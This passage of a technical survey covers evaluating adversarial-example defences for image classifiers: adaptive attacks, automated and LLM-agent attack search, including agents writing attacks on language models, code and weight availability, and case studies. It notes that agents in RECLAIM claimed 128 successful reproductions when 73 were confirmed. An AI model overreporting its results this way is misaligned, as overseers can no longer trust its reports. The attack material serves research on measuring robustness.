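| Soft outputs lead cross-entropy to spread probability over all the wrong classes | A targeted attack on each of the nine wrong classes |
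| The loss curves sharply near the image | PGD with gradients averaged over random nearby points |
| Rounding or resizing spoils the gradient | BPDA through that step |
| The student is random at test time | EOT, or no randomness at all if someone left dropout on by mistake |
| The student shares adversarial examples with its teacher but its own gradients hide them | Transfer from the teacher |
| None of the student's gradients is useful | Square Attack, then a decision-based attack for L∞ |

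An evaluator can try the first three adaptations in an afternoon, since they change only the attack's settings and loss. Curvature deserves the most effort because the defence's training loss did not constrain it.

The teacher is a better surrogate than an independent network because the student learned to copy it. The evaluator runs PGD on the teacher and tests the resulting images on the student. If the student still classifies a perturbed image correctly, the evaluator can start PGD on the student from that image, with the same perturbation limit around the original. This second run helps if the student's gradients are poor near the original image but reliable further away. A third version follows the gradient of the combined loss, L_student + λ · L_teacher.

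How well adversarial examples transfer from the teacher to the student depends on how closely the two networks agree away from the training images. They may not agree there at all, as in the one-pixel example, where the teacher has no adversarial examples to transfer. The evaluator therefore learns little about the student's robustness if transfer fails.

To combine the results, the evaluator counts an image as robust only if the student classifies it correctly both unaltered and after every attack:

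robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ Πₐ 1[f(x′ᵢₐ) = yᵢ]

Here x′ᵢₐ is what attack a makes of image i, with the unaltered image included as one of the attacks. The product is 1 if every attack fails and 0 if any succeeds. Suppose that, of 1,000 test images, the student classifies 850 correctly before any attack. PGD on the student and transfer from the teacher then give these invented counts:

| | Transfer fails | Transfer succeeds | Total |
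|---|---|---|---|
| PGD fails | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| PGD succeeds | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Total | 500 | 350 | 850 |

Each attack leaves 500 of the 1,000 images correctly classified, so a paper that reported the attacks separately would give 50% for each. Only 300 images are still classified correctly under both, so robust accuracy is at most 30%. With the same totals, the combined figure could be anything from 15%, if the attacks never succeeded on the same image, to 50%, if they always did. Real attacks usually overlap more than these. On one of Croce and Hein's networks, robust accuracy was 33.61% under targeted DLR, 31.19% under FAB, and 29.35% under all four parts combined.

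The 200 images on which only transfer succeeded also help the evaluator decide what to check next. If APGD with DLR breaks them too, the original attack failed because of its loss or step size. If only averaged gradients break them, curvature is the more likely cause. A random student needs a modified rule, because repeated attacks on one image will eventually cause an error by chance. Croce and Hein run each random model five times and, for each image, count the attack that does best on average.

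### Can a program do the adapting?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A year later, Yao and colleagues showed that a program could do much of the adaptation. It chooses from a library of attack algorithms, loss functions and changes to the network, including BPDA and the removal of layers. It first looks for changes that make the network easier to attack. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains. Two further rounds look for attacks that work on the images where earlier attacks failed.

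On 10 of 24 defended models, the attacks found by the automated search lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. On the rest, the search did about as well as AutoAttack, usually in less time. For defensive distillation, it chose APGD with a targeted DLR loss as its first attack, and robust accuracy fell to 2.71%, compared with 2.85% under AutoAttack. On the top adversarially trained models, it gained almost nothing over AutoAttack. Its largest gain was on a defence with a detector, where robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 31.6% under the best hand-made attack, and 26.87% under a sequence of eight attacks that the search found.

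The search can only combine attacks in its library, and it drops any that exceed a time limit. On one k-winners network, its result was 63.56% under the normal limit and 17.70% when each attack had 30 seconds per image. The search also has access only to the program that classifies images, with no information about how it was trained, so it could not try a distilled student's teacher as a surrogate.

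Other tools automate only the search for adversarial examples, and would not detect a component that the attack should remove. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack that learns which starting directions work against a particular model and stops attacking the hardest images. On nearly 50 models, it found lower robust accuracy than earlier methods with about a tenth of the steps. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) trains a small recurrent network to choose each step of the attack. The method beat AutoAttack on all 12 adversarially trained models tested when combined with more varied starting points.

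Attacks on image classifiers are well suited to automation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, break these defences far more effectively than any human could by hand, whereas attacks on ordinary computer systems still depend mainly on human ingenuity. Until recently, a person had to read the paper describing a defence and decide what PGD should optimise. Language-model agents can now do some of this work, and an ensemble of them broke 37% of the real-world defences in the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new white-box attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without access to the earlier attacks, but human experts also build on earlier attacks, and the 2020 claim no longer holds as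 a general rule.

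## How often can a published defence be obtained and run?

To run an adaptive attack on a published defence, an evaluator needs a trained model. If the weights are public, the evaluator can download the model tested in the paper. If only the code is public, the evaluator has to train a copy, and if neither is, the evaluator must implement the defence from its description before training it. The available counts suggest that most recent papers at leading conferences come with code, that only about a third also come with weights, and that old research code often fails to run.

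### What the standards ask for

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who propose a defence to publish the full source code and the trained model. They list this among the precautions against flaws that can completely invalidate a paper's claims. Even a careful evaluation can contain a subtle mistake, and outsiders are much more likely to find it if they can test the defence themselves. A conference paper, often limited to eight pages, may not have room for every detail, so the code serves as the definitive description. Releasing the weights matters most when other researchers cannot afford to train the model. The released model should also be the one used for the published results, because attack results on a different model are not strictly comparable with the paper's.

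The guidelines also recommend providing installation instructions and a one-line script that runs the complete defence on an input. Authors usually write their code to process a whole test set quickly, but an outsider first needs a simple version that is certainly correct. The script also makes it less likely that someone will attack the network but forget to include its preprocessing.

Without code, an evaluator may spend most of the project rebuilding the defence. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, re-implementing them took five times as long as evaluating them. Missing code can also lead to disputes about what an attack has broken, as it later did with Sabre.

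Authors still don't always follow the guidelines, which are only advice. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. Its first recommendation was that every paper on these defences should provide source code.

### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench can enforce its rules, because its maintainers decide which models appear on the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier:

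- **Classifiers with mostly zero gradients**, for example because they round their inputs. Remedies such as BPDA need adapting to each defence.
- **Classifiers that use randomness at test time.** Their predictions vary from run to run, so robust accuracy has a different meaning for them, and the noise weakens standard attacks.
- **Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input.** Computing gradients through the optimisation is very difficult or extremely expensive.

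Croce and colleagues argue that these designs often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack tests them reliably.

Most distilled students satisfy the rules because they are ordinary deterministic networks. The single frozen classifier to which Boytsov and colleagues added a front end also satisfies them, so the rules do not exclude every model with masked gradients. AutoAttack checks for masked gradients separately, and prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. All of Boytsov and colleagues' single models would have triggered this warning.

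Croce and colleagues added the warning because of the k-winners network. The original paper reported 52.4% accuracy for it. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it further to 7.40%.

A new entry also needs a public paper and the model's weights, but the authors may share the weights privately. Croce and colleagues accept temporary entries without weights if the authors ran AutoAttack themselves. They mark these entries as unverified and may remove them later. A place on the leaderboard therefore does not guarantee that outsiders can download the model. In 2021, the L∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had 63 entries, but RobustBench's public collection, the Model Zoo, had 39 models for the same setting. Some of the other models may have been available elsewhere, because the Model Zoo accepted only PyTorch models and needed the authors'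 permission.

Anyone can load a model from the collection with two lines of code. Before the collection existed, researchers usually tested new L∞ attacks on just two well-known defences, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and TRADES, which made it hard to tell attacks apart. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best two attacks on the leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points. The collection also supplies robust teachers for distillation, so researchers don't have to train their own.

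RobustBench has also made large studies of transfer attacks possible. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tried nine attacks on 92 defended models from RobustBench and 98 undefended models from elsewhere. Adversarial examples worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, even the least effective defended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended targets by an average of 4.61 points more than undefended surrogates did. An evaluator who uses transfer attacks to test a supposedly robust student should therefore include a robust surrogate.

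RobustBench's description of its software still lists the three restrictions, with an exception for defences with provable guarantees. The L∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 has grown to 98 models, which Bunzel examined in 2026. But work on the code seems to have slowed. In August 2025, the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms listed the most recent update as 31 March.

### How many papers come with code that runs

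The most detailed count for adversarial-example defences comes from *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that Carlini and colleagues described in March 2025. They searched ten years of papers on the preprint server arXiv for defences that language-model agents could try to break.

| Step | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Collect almost all papers | 612,495 |
| Keep those that a simple text classifier links to adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
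| Keep those that GPT-4o considers possible defences | 1,652 |
| Keep those that link to code and that people confirm are defences, distinct from one another | 211 |
| Keep those whose code people can get to run | 46 |

The 46 papers gave 51 implementations, because some papers proposed several defences and some defences had more than one implementation.

Most of the 211 failed at the last step, usually because libraries were outdated or instructions for installing the software or training a new model were missing. Carlini and colleagues stress that these failures do not mean the papers are wrong. In many cases, the team could not create a working Python environment.

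The share of defence papers with released code is probably well above the 13% (211 out of 1,652) in the table. The 1,652 papers include many that are not defences, because Carlini and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep doubtful cases. They then left out defences that closely resembled others, even those with released code, and this removed most of the dozens of variants of adversarial training. The 22% (46 out of 211) is not a release rate either, because it depends on effort, and Carlini and colleagues spent only a few hours on each defence. It also does not measure whether the code reproduces the published accuracy, and they warn that some of their 51 implementations may be simplified or use poor settings.

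Other papers report much higher rates of code availability. Tramèr and colleagues had code for all thirteen defences they broke in 2020, but they chose which defences to attack, so the sample is not representative. In the review of backdoor defences, about 80% of 183 papers provided source code. Nearly all of the 183 came from nine leading conferences, whereas *AutoAdvExBench* drew on preprints of every quality. Abad and colleagues also counted whether code was available, not whether it ran.

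None of these counts covers weights. For machine learning in general, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model agent to check what had been released with 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The agent found code, data and weights for 33%, code without weights for 44%, and no code for 13%. The remaining papers had no experiments or relied on inaccessible material. Only about 43% of the papers with code also had weights. If defences follow the same pattern, an evaluator who has the code will have to retrain the model more often than not. Salunkhe and colleagues checked the agent's judgements by hand only for a smaller set of papers.

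People can reproduce far more than 22% when the code is recent and they have more time. In *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), people tried to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 ICML 2026 conference papers, with the option of using coding agents.

| Outcome | Share of results |
|---|---|
| Matched the published number | 70.3% |
| Ran but gave a different number | 12.5% |
| Failed because of missing files, dependencies or bugs | 12.7% |
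| Needed too much compute or restricted access | 4.4% |

Wang and colleagues excluded papers whose code or files were unavailable, so the 70.3% success rate applies only to papers where both were available. These papers' code was also new, while some defences in *AutoAdvExBench* relied on libraries that were years old.

### What it costs to train a defence again

The computing cost is modest for a small CIFAR-10 student. Goldblum and colleagues needed 41 hours for adversarial distillation, which would cost $82 at the $2 per hour that Salunkhe and colleagues use for an H100, a current data-centre graphics card (GPU). An H100 would need fewer hours than a card from 2019, so the cost should be lower. Most of the training time goes on the attack. With 7-step PGD, for example, each weight update takes eight gradient calculations instead of one.

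A single run is rarely enough, though. Suppose a paper doesn't give the weight λ on the teacher's soft labels. Robust accuracy is so sensitive to λ that an evaluator cannot safely guess it. Trying five values by adversarial distillation would take 205 GPU-hours, and training four more copies with the best value, to see how much they vary, would take another 164. All 369 hours would cost about $740. If the teacher's weights are missing too, the evaluator must also train the teacher, and Goldblum and colleagues' WideResNet teachers had about 20 times as many parameters as the student.

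ImageNet is much more expensive. A rough estimate can start from the CIFAR-10 figure:

GPU-hours ≈ 41 × (1,281,167 / 50,000) × r × e

The fraction is the ratio of the numbers of training images, r is the extra computation per image, and e is the number of passes through the data relative to the CIFAR-10 run. ImageNet classifiers typically take images of 224 × 224 pixels, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, but they shrink the image in their early layers, so r is much smaller than 49. If r is between 3 and 10 and e is one half, training one student would take roughly 1,600 to 5,200 hours on the same card, or about $3,000 to $10,000 at $2 an hour. A faster card or an attack with fewer steps could cut this several-fold, while a larger student would raise it.

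Defensive distillation and Boytsov and colleagues' front end are far cheaper to repeat, because neither needs a long run of adversarial training.

Evaluators often have to make such estimates because papers omit the figures. Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing 100 papers required for their benchmark, and could take this directly from only 20 of them. Abad and colleagues found that backdoor papers rarely report running time. Their own 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each.

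### Agents that attack defences

Language-model agents could reduce the human work, which is often a bigger obstacle than the computing. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the usual limit. The attack succeeds if it brings the model's accuracy below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. In March 2025, the best agent Carlini and colleagues tested, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real implementations, or 21%. It worked in four stages:

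| Stage | Implementations that passed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image in a standard format | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had computed any gradients. Old software was especially difficult for agents, as it had been for people. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Giving the agents the paper as well as the code did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

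These scores were soon out of date. By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues had reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and that an ensemble of agents broke 37%. The ensemble also broke 87% of a separate set of defences rewritten for teaching, so untidy code was still a large part of the difficulty with the real ones. Developers have since released several generations of models, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. In March 2026, *Claudini* proposed attacks developed by agents as the minimum standard for evaluating any defence.

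### Agents that reproduce research code

Agents have also become much better at running other people's research code. In the benchmark *CORE-Bench Hard*, an agent receives only a paper's code and must install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Salunkhe and colleagues write that recent models have effectively saturated the benchmark. However, it includes only papers whose code is known to work.

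Wang and colleagues tested four agents on the 1,029 results that people had reproduced. Using the authors' original code, the agents reproduced 76.4% on average. Wang and colleagues then had another agent prepare a package for each paper, with repaired code, a working software environment, scripts to launch each experiment, and a guide. With these packages, the average rose to 92.6%, and all four agents exceeded 90%. Removing the repaired code or the software environment from the packages reduced the agents' success the most. This supports the 2019 advice to publish installation instructions and a simple script with the code.

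The scores in *RECLAIM* are much lower. Each agent had to reproduce one central result per paper, whether or not anyone had reproduced it before.

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest agents would probably do better than those tested. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so computing time was not the main obstacle. The most common error, made in 63 of 400 runs, was reimplementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

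Retraining also adds failures that are hard to interpret. For papers without weights, 37 of 132 runs followed the method faithfully but missed the published number, compared with 24 of 136 for papers with weights. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions, so they could not tell an agent's mistake from ordinary variation between training runs or hardware. An evaluator has the same difficulty when a retrained defence is less robust than its paper claims.

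Agents' own reports also need checking. Agents in *RECLAIM* reported 128 successful reproductions, but the audit confirmed 73 and found that some agents had succeeded without recognising it.

In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, but counted only 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one team's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence that the paper is wrong.

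## What does an attack on a retrained copy prove about the original?

An evaluator who lacks the original network's weights and trains a copy instead will find adversarial examples for the copy. Those examples show how fragile the copy is, but how much they show about the original depends on how similar the two networks are. The evaluator can judge that similarity only by comparing the copy's results with those reported in the paper.

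### One model or a training method

Most defence papers make two claims. One is about a particular network, for example that it has 50% robust accuracy at 8/255. The other is about the method, that anyone who follows it will get a network about as robust.

Attacking a retrained copy is a direct test of the claim that the method produces robust networks. If several faithful copies fail under a stronger attack, the method doesn't reliably produce robust networks, even if the original is robust. To conclude anything about the original, the evaluator must also assume that it was trained the same way. Suppose four copies all fail, and the original differs from them only in its random seed. Before the attack, each of the five networks was equally likely to be the only robust one, so the chance that only the original would withstand the attack was at most 1 in 5. Lowering that bound to 1 in 20 would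 take 19 copies.

An evaluator can usually learn more about the original from why the attack succeeded than from how many retrained copies it broke. If the attack worked by bypassing a component that hides the gradients, and the original has the same component, it will probably work on the original too. Defensive distillation saturates the softmax regardless of the random seed, so Carlini and Wagner's re-implementation was good evidence about the networks that Papernot and colleagues had trained.

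An attack on a copy can also discredit the paper's evaluation without settling how robust the original is. Suppose the paper reports 50% robust accuracy, and its attack also leaves a retrained copy with 50%, but a better attack leaves the same copy with 10%. This shows that the paper's attack can overstate the robustness of such networks by at least 40 points, so the reported 50% is no longer good evidence. The original's robust accuracy is unknown, and it would be wrong to report it as 10%.

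### Four possible outcomes

| What happens to the copy | What it supports about the method | What it supports about the original |
|---|---|---|
| It matches the reported clean and robust accuracy under the authors' attack, then falls to a stronger attack | The method does not give the claimed robustness | The published figure is unreliable, and the original is probably fragile for the same reason |
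| It is weaker from the start, under the authors' own attack | The published description may not be enough to reproduce the result | Very little |
| It resists every attack | The method may work | The original may be robust too |
| Nobody can train it | Nothing about robustness | Nothing about robustness |

A retrained copy that matches the original's published accuracy under the paper's own attack may still differ from it, because the original could be robust while the copy only masks its gradients. This becomes less likely as the copy reproduces more of the published figures. If the copy matches them under FGSM, PGD at several perturbation limits and a black-box attack, masking in the copy would have to produce the same accuracy as real robustness in the original under every attack.

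A copy may be weaker than the original from the start because the paper omits a detail, the evaluator's code contains a mistake, the copy's seed was unlucky, or the original's was lucky. Luck matters more if the authors trained several networks and reported the best. If robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten networks will be about 2.3 points above the average. That could explain a gap of two or three points but not one of 15. Breaking such a copy with a stronger attack adds little evidence about the original, because the copy never had the robustness the paper reports.

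If the copy withstands the attacks, its measured robust accuracy is still only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and the result is only as reliable as the attacks used. Reporting how those attacks score on Zimmermann and colleagues' test, which uses planted adversarial examples, would help readers judge them. The copy might also be more robust than the original, for instance if the evaluator fixed a faulty PGD search while rebuilding an adversarial distillation method.

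When retraining fails because code or data is missing, the defence has not been tested, so it has not been refuted. The evaluator can still report where the attempt stopped, which may prompt the authors to supply what is missing.

### The procedure in order

1. **Reconstruct the recipe and list every guess.** For a distilled student, the list covers the teacher, temperature, label weight λ, attack used in training, data augmentation, learning rate and stopping point. Each entry should say whether the setting came from the paper, the code or the evaluator. Some guesses matter far more than others. In Goldblum and colleagues' tests, for example, robust accuracy depended much more on λ than on the temperature.

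2. **Match the clean accuracy.** This catches gross errors but says little about robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found that networks with similarly high clean accuracy could have low or high accuracy under attack, depending on the learning rate. Accuracy under attack also peaked early in training and then fell, so a copy that trains for too long can look fine on unaltered images.

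3. **Match the reported robust accuracy with the original attack.** The limit, loss, steps and test images should be the same, and so should the way of counting. For one randomised model on CIFAR-100, Fort and Lakshminarayanan report 48.16% adversarial accuracy, but their columns for the two component attacks show 40.63% and 37.32%. The headline figure appears to come from feeding the attacked images back into the network, which can get some of them right on a second pass. An evaluator who compared 37% with 48% might reject a good copy.

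4. **Train several seeds.** Five copies give a rough idea of the normal variation. If an important setting is a guess, the evaluator should also train copies with other plausible values.

5. **Attack.** The attack must stay within the distance measure and limit that the paper states. Carlini and colleagues regard an attack outside them as useful research but not as a break of the defence. They also advise testing any new attack on defences already known to be broken, and on networks that the evaluator has broken on purpose. It helps to develop the attack on one copy and then run it on the others with the same settings, because success there shows that it was not tuned to a single network.

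6. **Ask the authors.** The evaluator sends the list of guesses, the copy's results, the attack code and the finished adversarial examples, and asks for the weights. If the authors won't share them, they can run the attack themselves. Both sides should agree in writing on the version under test, because a defence can change during the discussion. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes telling a defence's developers about a bug in their evaluation, after which they proposed an additional component.

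7. **Publish the copy.** Without its weights, training code and adversarial examples, readers can check the attack no better than they could check the defence. Finding a place to publish may be harder than doing the work. *Position* (2025) proposes that machine-learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques, partly because flawed papers waste the time of researchers who build on them.

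### How much error to expect

If an attack leaves a share p of n randomly chosen test images correctly classified, the standard error of that share is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 50%, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points for 100 images and 1.6 for 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 40% to 60% with 100 images and from 47% to 53% with 1,000.

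Variation between seeds comes on top of this. Let σ be the standard deviation of robust accuracy between copies trained with different seeds. If the evaluator tests k copies on the same n images, the standard error of their average is approximately

SE ≈ √( σ²/k + p(1 − p)/n )

Only the seed term shrinks as k grows. The copies tend to fail on the same images, so an unusually hard sample is hard for all of them. With p = 50% and an assumed σ of 1.5 points, the formula gives these standard errors:

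| Test images | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |

Training four more copies hardly improves the estimate with 100 images, but halves the error with 10,000. Five copies also give only a rough value for σ, since the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

A comparison between the copies and the paper must also allow for chance in the original's training, because the original is a single network. Suppose the paper reports 50% on 1,000 images, five copies average 46% on a different 1,000, and the standard deviation between training runs is 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference is √(1.5² × 1.2 + 2.5 + 2.5), or about 2.8 points, so the four-point gap could easily be chance. If both results came from the same images, most of the sampling error would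 cancel and the standard error could be as low as 1.6 points. The same gap would then suggest a real mismatch.

Seed variation doesn't affect the comparison between two attacks on the same copy. If the stronger attack fools the copy on every image the weaker one did, plus a share d of the images, the standard error of the drop in accuracy is √(d(1 − d)/n), where n is the number of images. For a drop of 40 points measured on 100 images, that is 4.9 points. A hundred images are therefore enough to show a large drop in accuracy, but too few to show that a copy closely matches the original.

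### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" case

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence starts with a ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet. Each CIFAR image enters as a stack of four versions at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. A small classifier on each of many layers produces its own logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest value that any layer gives that class and outputs the third-highest result. This is meant to stop an attacker from changing the decision by fooling one layer very strongly.

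The paper reports robust accuracy of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 for three such networks combined, tested with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. Adding some adversarial training raised these to 78.13% and 51.28%, above the leading RobustBench results of 73.71% and 42.67%. The CIFAR-10 results came from 128 images, which gives the 78.13% a standard error of 3.7 points, so the lead of 4.4 points could be chance. The lead on CIFAR-100, measured on 512 images, is about four standard errors.

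Zhang and colleagues trained the defence from its official code. Their copies classified 88.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 64.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. Under AutoAttack they scored 61.8% and 47.9%, consistent with the figures in the code's repository. Two adapted attacks then lowered these scores in stages, with results for 100 test images and a limit of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
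|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, transferred from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| APGD, with transfer and averaging | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| The same, with a larger limit at the start | 15.3% | 16.0% |
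| The same, with 1,000 steps | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of both attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest difference at a single stage came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' logits, which made the network much easier to attack. That result alone didn't show that CrossMax was masking gradients, since removing a component that made the network robust would have the same effect. But many adversarial examples made on the averaged version also fooled the complete defence, so CrossMax had been hiding them from the gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had concluded from their own tests that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients.

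The averaging stage uses expectation over transformation, which averages each gradient over up to 100 random draws. The larger starting limit lets APGD move up to 3ε from the original image for the first 30% of its steps and up to 2ε for the next 30%. For the remaining steps the limit is ε, so the final images are within ε of the original.

The drops in accuracy are too large to be explained by chance. On 100 images, the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy fell by 51 points, about ten standard errors, and the CIFAR-100 copy's fell by 34 points, about seven. Zhang and colleagues ran everything ten times because the defence is random, and the robust accuracies in the table had standard deviations of 1.3 to 4.0 points across runs. They don't report how much separately trained copies differ.

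The paper's larger models, including the combinations of three networks and the versions with adversarial training, remain untested because neither the models nor their training code is public. They use the same random inputs and CrossMax rule, so their AutoAttack scores are unreliable. The adversarial training used FGSM, which is another known cause of masking. Still, the attack on the smaller copies doesn't establish how much accuracy the larger models would keep.

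### A bug in the attack

The results above are corrected. The evaluators' first report, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), described accuracy near zero, but its attack had exceeded the perturbation limit. Fort discovered this when he tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of every perturbation, got different results, and then examined the evaluators' code. He describes this in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The evaluators acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, within weeks of publishing the report.

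The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its changes to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could grow by 8/255 per round. When Fort replicated the attack, the total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 16 rounds it could exceed half of the pixel range, which is enough to turn any image plain grey, and after 20 it could reach 160/255.

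Zhang and colleagues now use one script to run the attack and save the finished images to disk, and a separate script to evaluate them against the original defence and data. The second script can measure each image's distance from its original without relying on the attack code's calculations. The corrected report also includes a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who contributed the APGD attack. The two attacks' results are within 2.5 points of each other on both datasets, which makes another serious bug less likely.

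Fort, the defence's inventor, also objected that the evaluators had attacked a demonstration version. He tested a stronger version with all 54 layers of the ResNet-152 and reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under adaptive attacks that stayed within the limit. This is a fair reason not to apply the copy's 13.6% to every version. But if the figure is close to 20%, his own attacks cut accuracy to less than half of the 46.29% that the paper reports for a single network of this kind.

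He also argues that some successful attacks change what the picture shows. At a lecture, he showed two attacked images with a short list of classes, and the audience chose the same wrong labels as the model. If people no longer see the original class, the changed prediction is not clearly an error. But two images can't account for drops of 34 and 51 points, and only some of the perturbations in Zhang and colleagues' examples look like anything recognisable.

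### DEEPSEC and faulty re-implementations

Evaluators who rebuild attacks and defences themselves can introduce errors, as happened with DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform by Ling and colleagues for comparing attacks and defences. In *Poster*, Carlini checked four of its attacks and one of its defences and found a significant flaw in each. On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3, DEEPSEC's FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version succeeded on 66% against the same model. DEEPSEC's PGD succeeded on 82.4%, where earlier work had reported 100%. Its JSMA reached 76%, against 95% for the implementation in the CleverHans library.

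When DEEPSEC retrained Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training defence, it mixed unaltered images into the training data, used a smaller network than the original paper calls for, and stopped after 20 epochs instead of 83. It then ranked the defence below a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results. Carlini suggests that the faulty copy may explain the ranking.

A badly trained copy makes a defence look weaker than it is, and a badly written attack makes it look stronger. If an evaluator retrains the defence and also rewrites the attack, the two errors can cancel and produce a misleading match with the published figure. Running the original paper's attack code, or a well-tested library, avoids this.

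In DEEPSEC's results, an attack on MNIST did worse with a perturbation limit of 0.6 than with 0.2, which cannot happen if the attack works properly. The paper also gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so a gap between two single runs would have to be about 19 points to be clearly more than chance.

Some of DEEPSEC's success rates had different denominators because it counted only images that already fooled an undefended network. That left 134 images for a one-step attack and all 1,000 for its iterative version. On the adversarially trained network, the one-step attack had the higher success rate, 39% against 16.3%, even though it fooled only about 52 images and the iterative attack fooled about 163.

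DEEPSEC also made its adversarial examples on an undefended network and transferred them to the defended ones. Carlini (2019) began an online exchange about this with *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. The platform's maintainer replied that the paper had openly assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The maintainer added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, that nobody can prove which one is best, and that users could load most of the defended models into DEEPSEC and attack them directly. Carlini answered that the paper should then state that its general conclusions apply only to transferred attacks. A conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against white-box attacks.

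The maintainer is right that no adaptive attack is provably the best, but that doesn't make transferring attacks from an undefended network a good substitute. The reply also doesn't address the faults in the code.

### Do withheld weights protect a model?

If adversarial examples made on a copy also fool the original, keeping the weights private gives limited protection. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, measured this for a neural network that Google uses to identify file types. With the weights, an attack that changed ten bytes of a file succeeded 90% of the time. When they worked out the changes on a copy trained with a different seed, the attack succeeded against the original 35% of the time. Attacking several copies at once raised this rate, and with enough copies it approached the rate achieved with the weights.

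That network had no defence against adversarial examples, so the exact rates may not carry over to a distilled image classifier. But adversarially trained classifiers also share many adversarial examples. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, an attack computed on an independently trained copy lowered accuracy by about 60% as much as the white-box attack did.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to depend on a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Weights meet neither condition well, because replacing them takes a new training run and an attacker can use the model's answers to train a surrogate. Nasr and colleagues got much better protection from a secret key that scrambles the input before the network sees it. They trained 512 copies with other keys and still could not transfer attacks effectively from them. But stronger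 scrambling made the classifier less accurate, an attacker with full access could still break it, and it is unclear whether the method would work for harder tasks.

An evaluator can also use transfer to test the original without its weights. The authors can run the saved adversarial examples on their own network and report how many it misclassifies. If it gets 40 of 100 permitted images wrong, its accuracy on that sample under attack is at most 60%, however poor the copy was.

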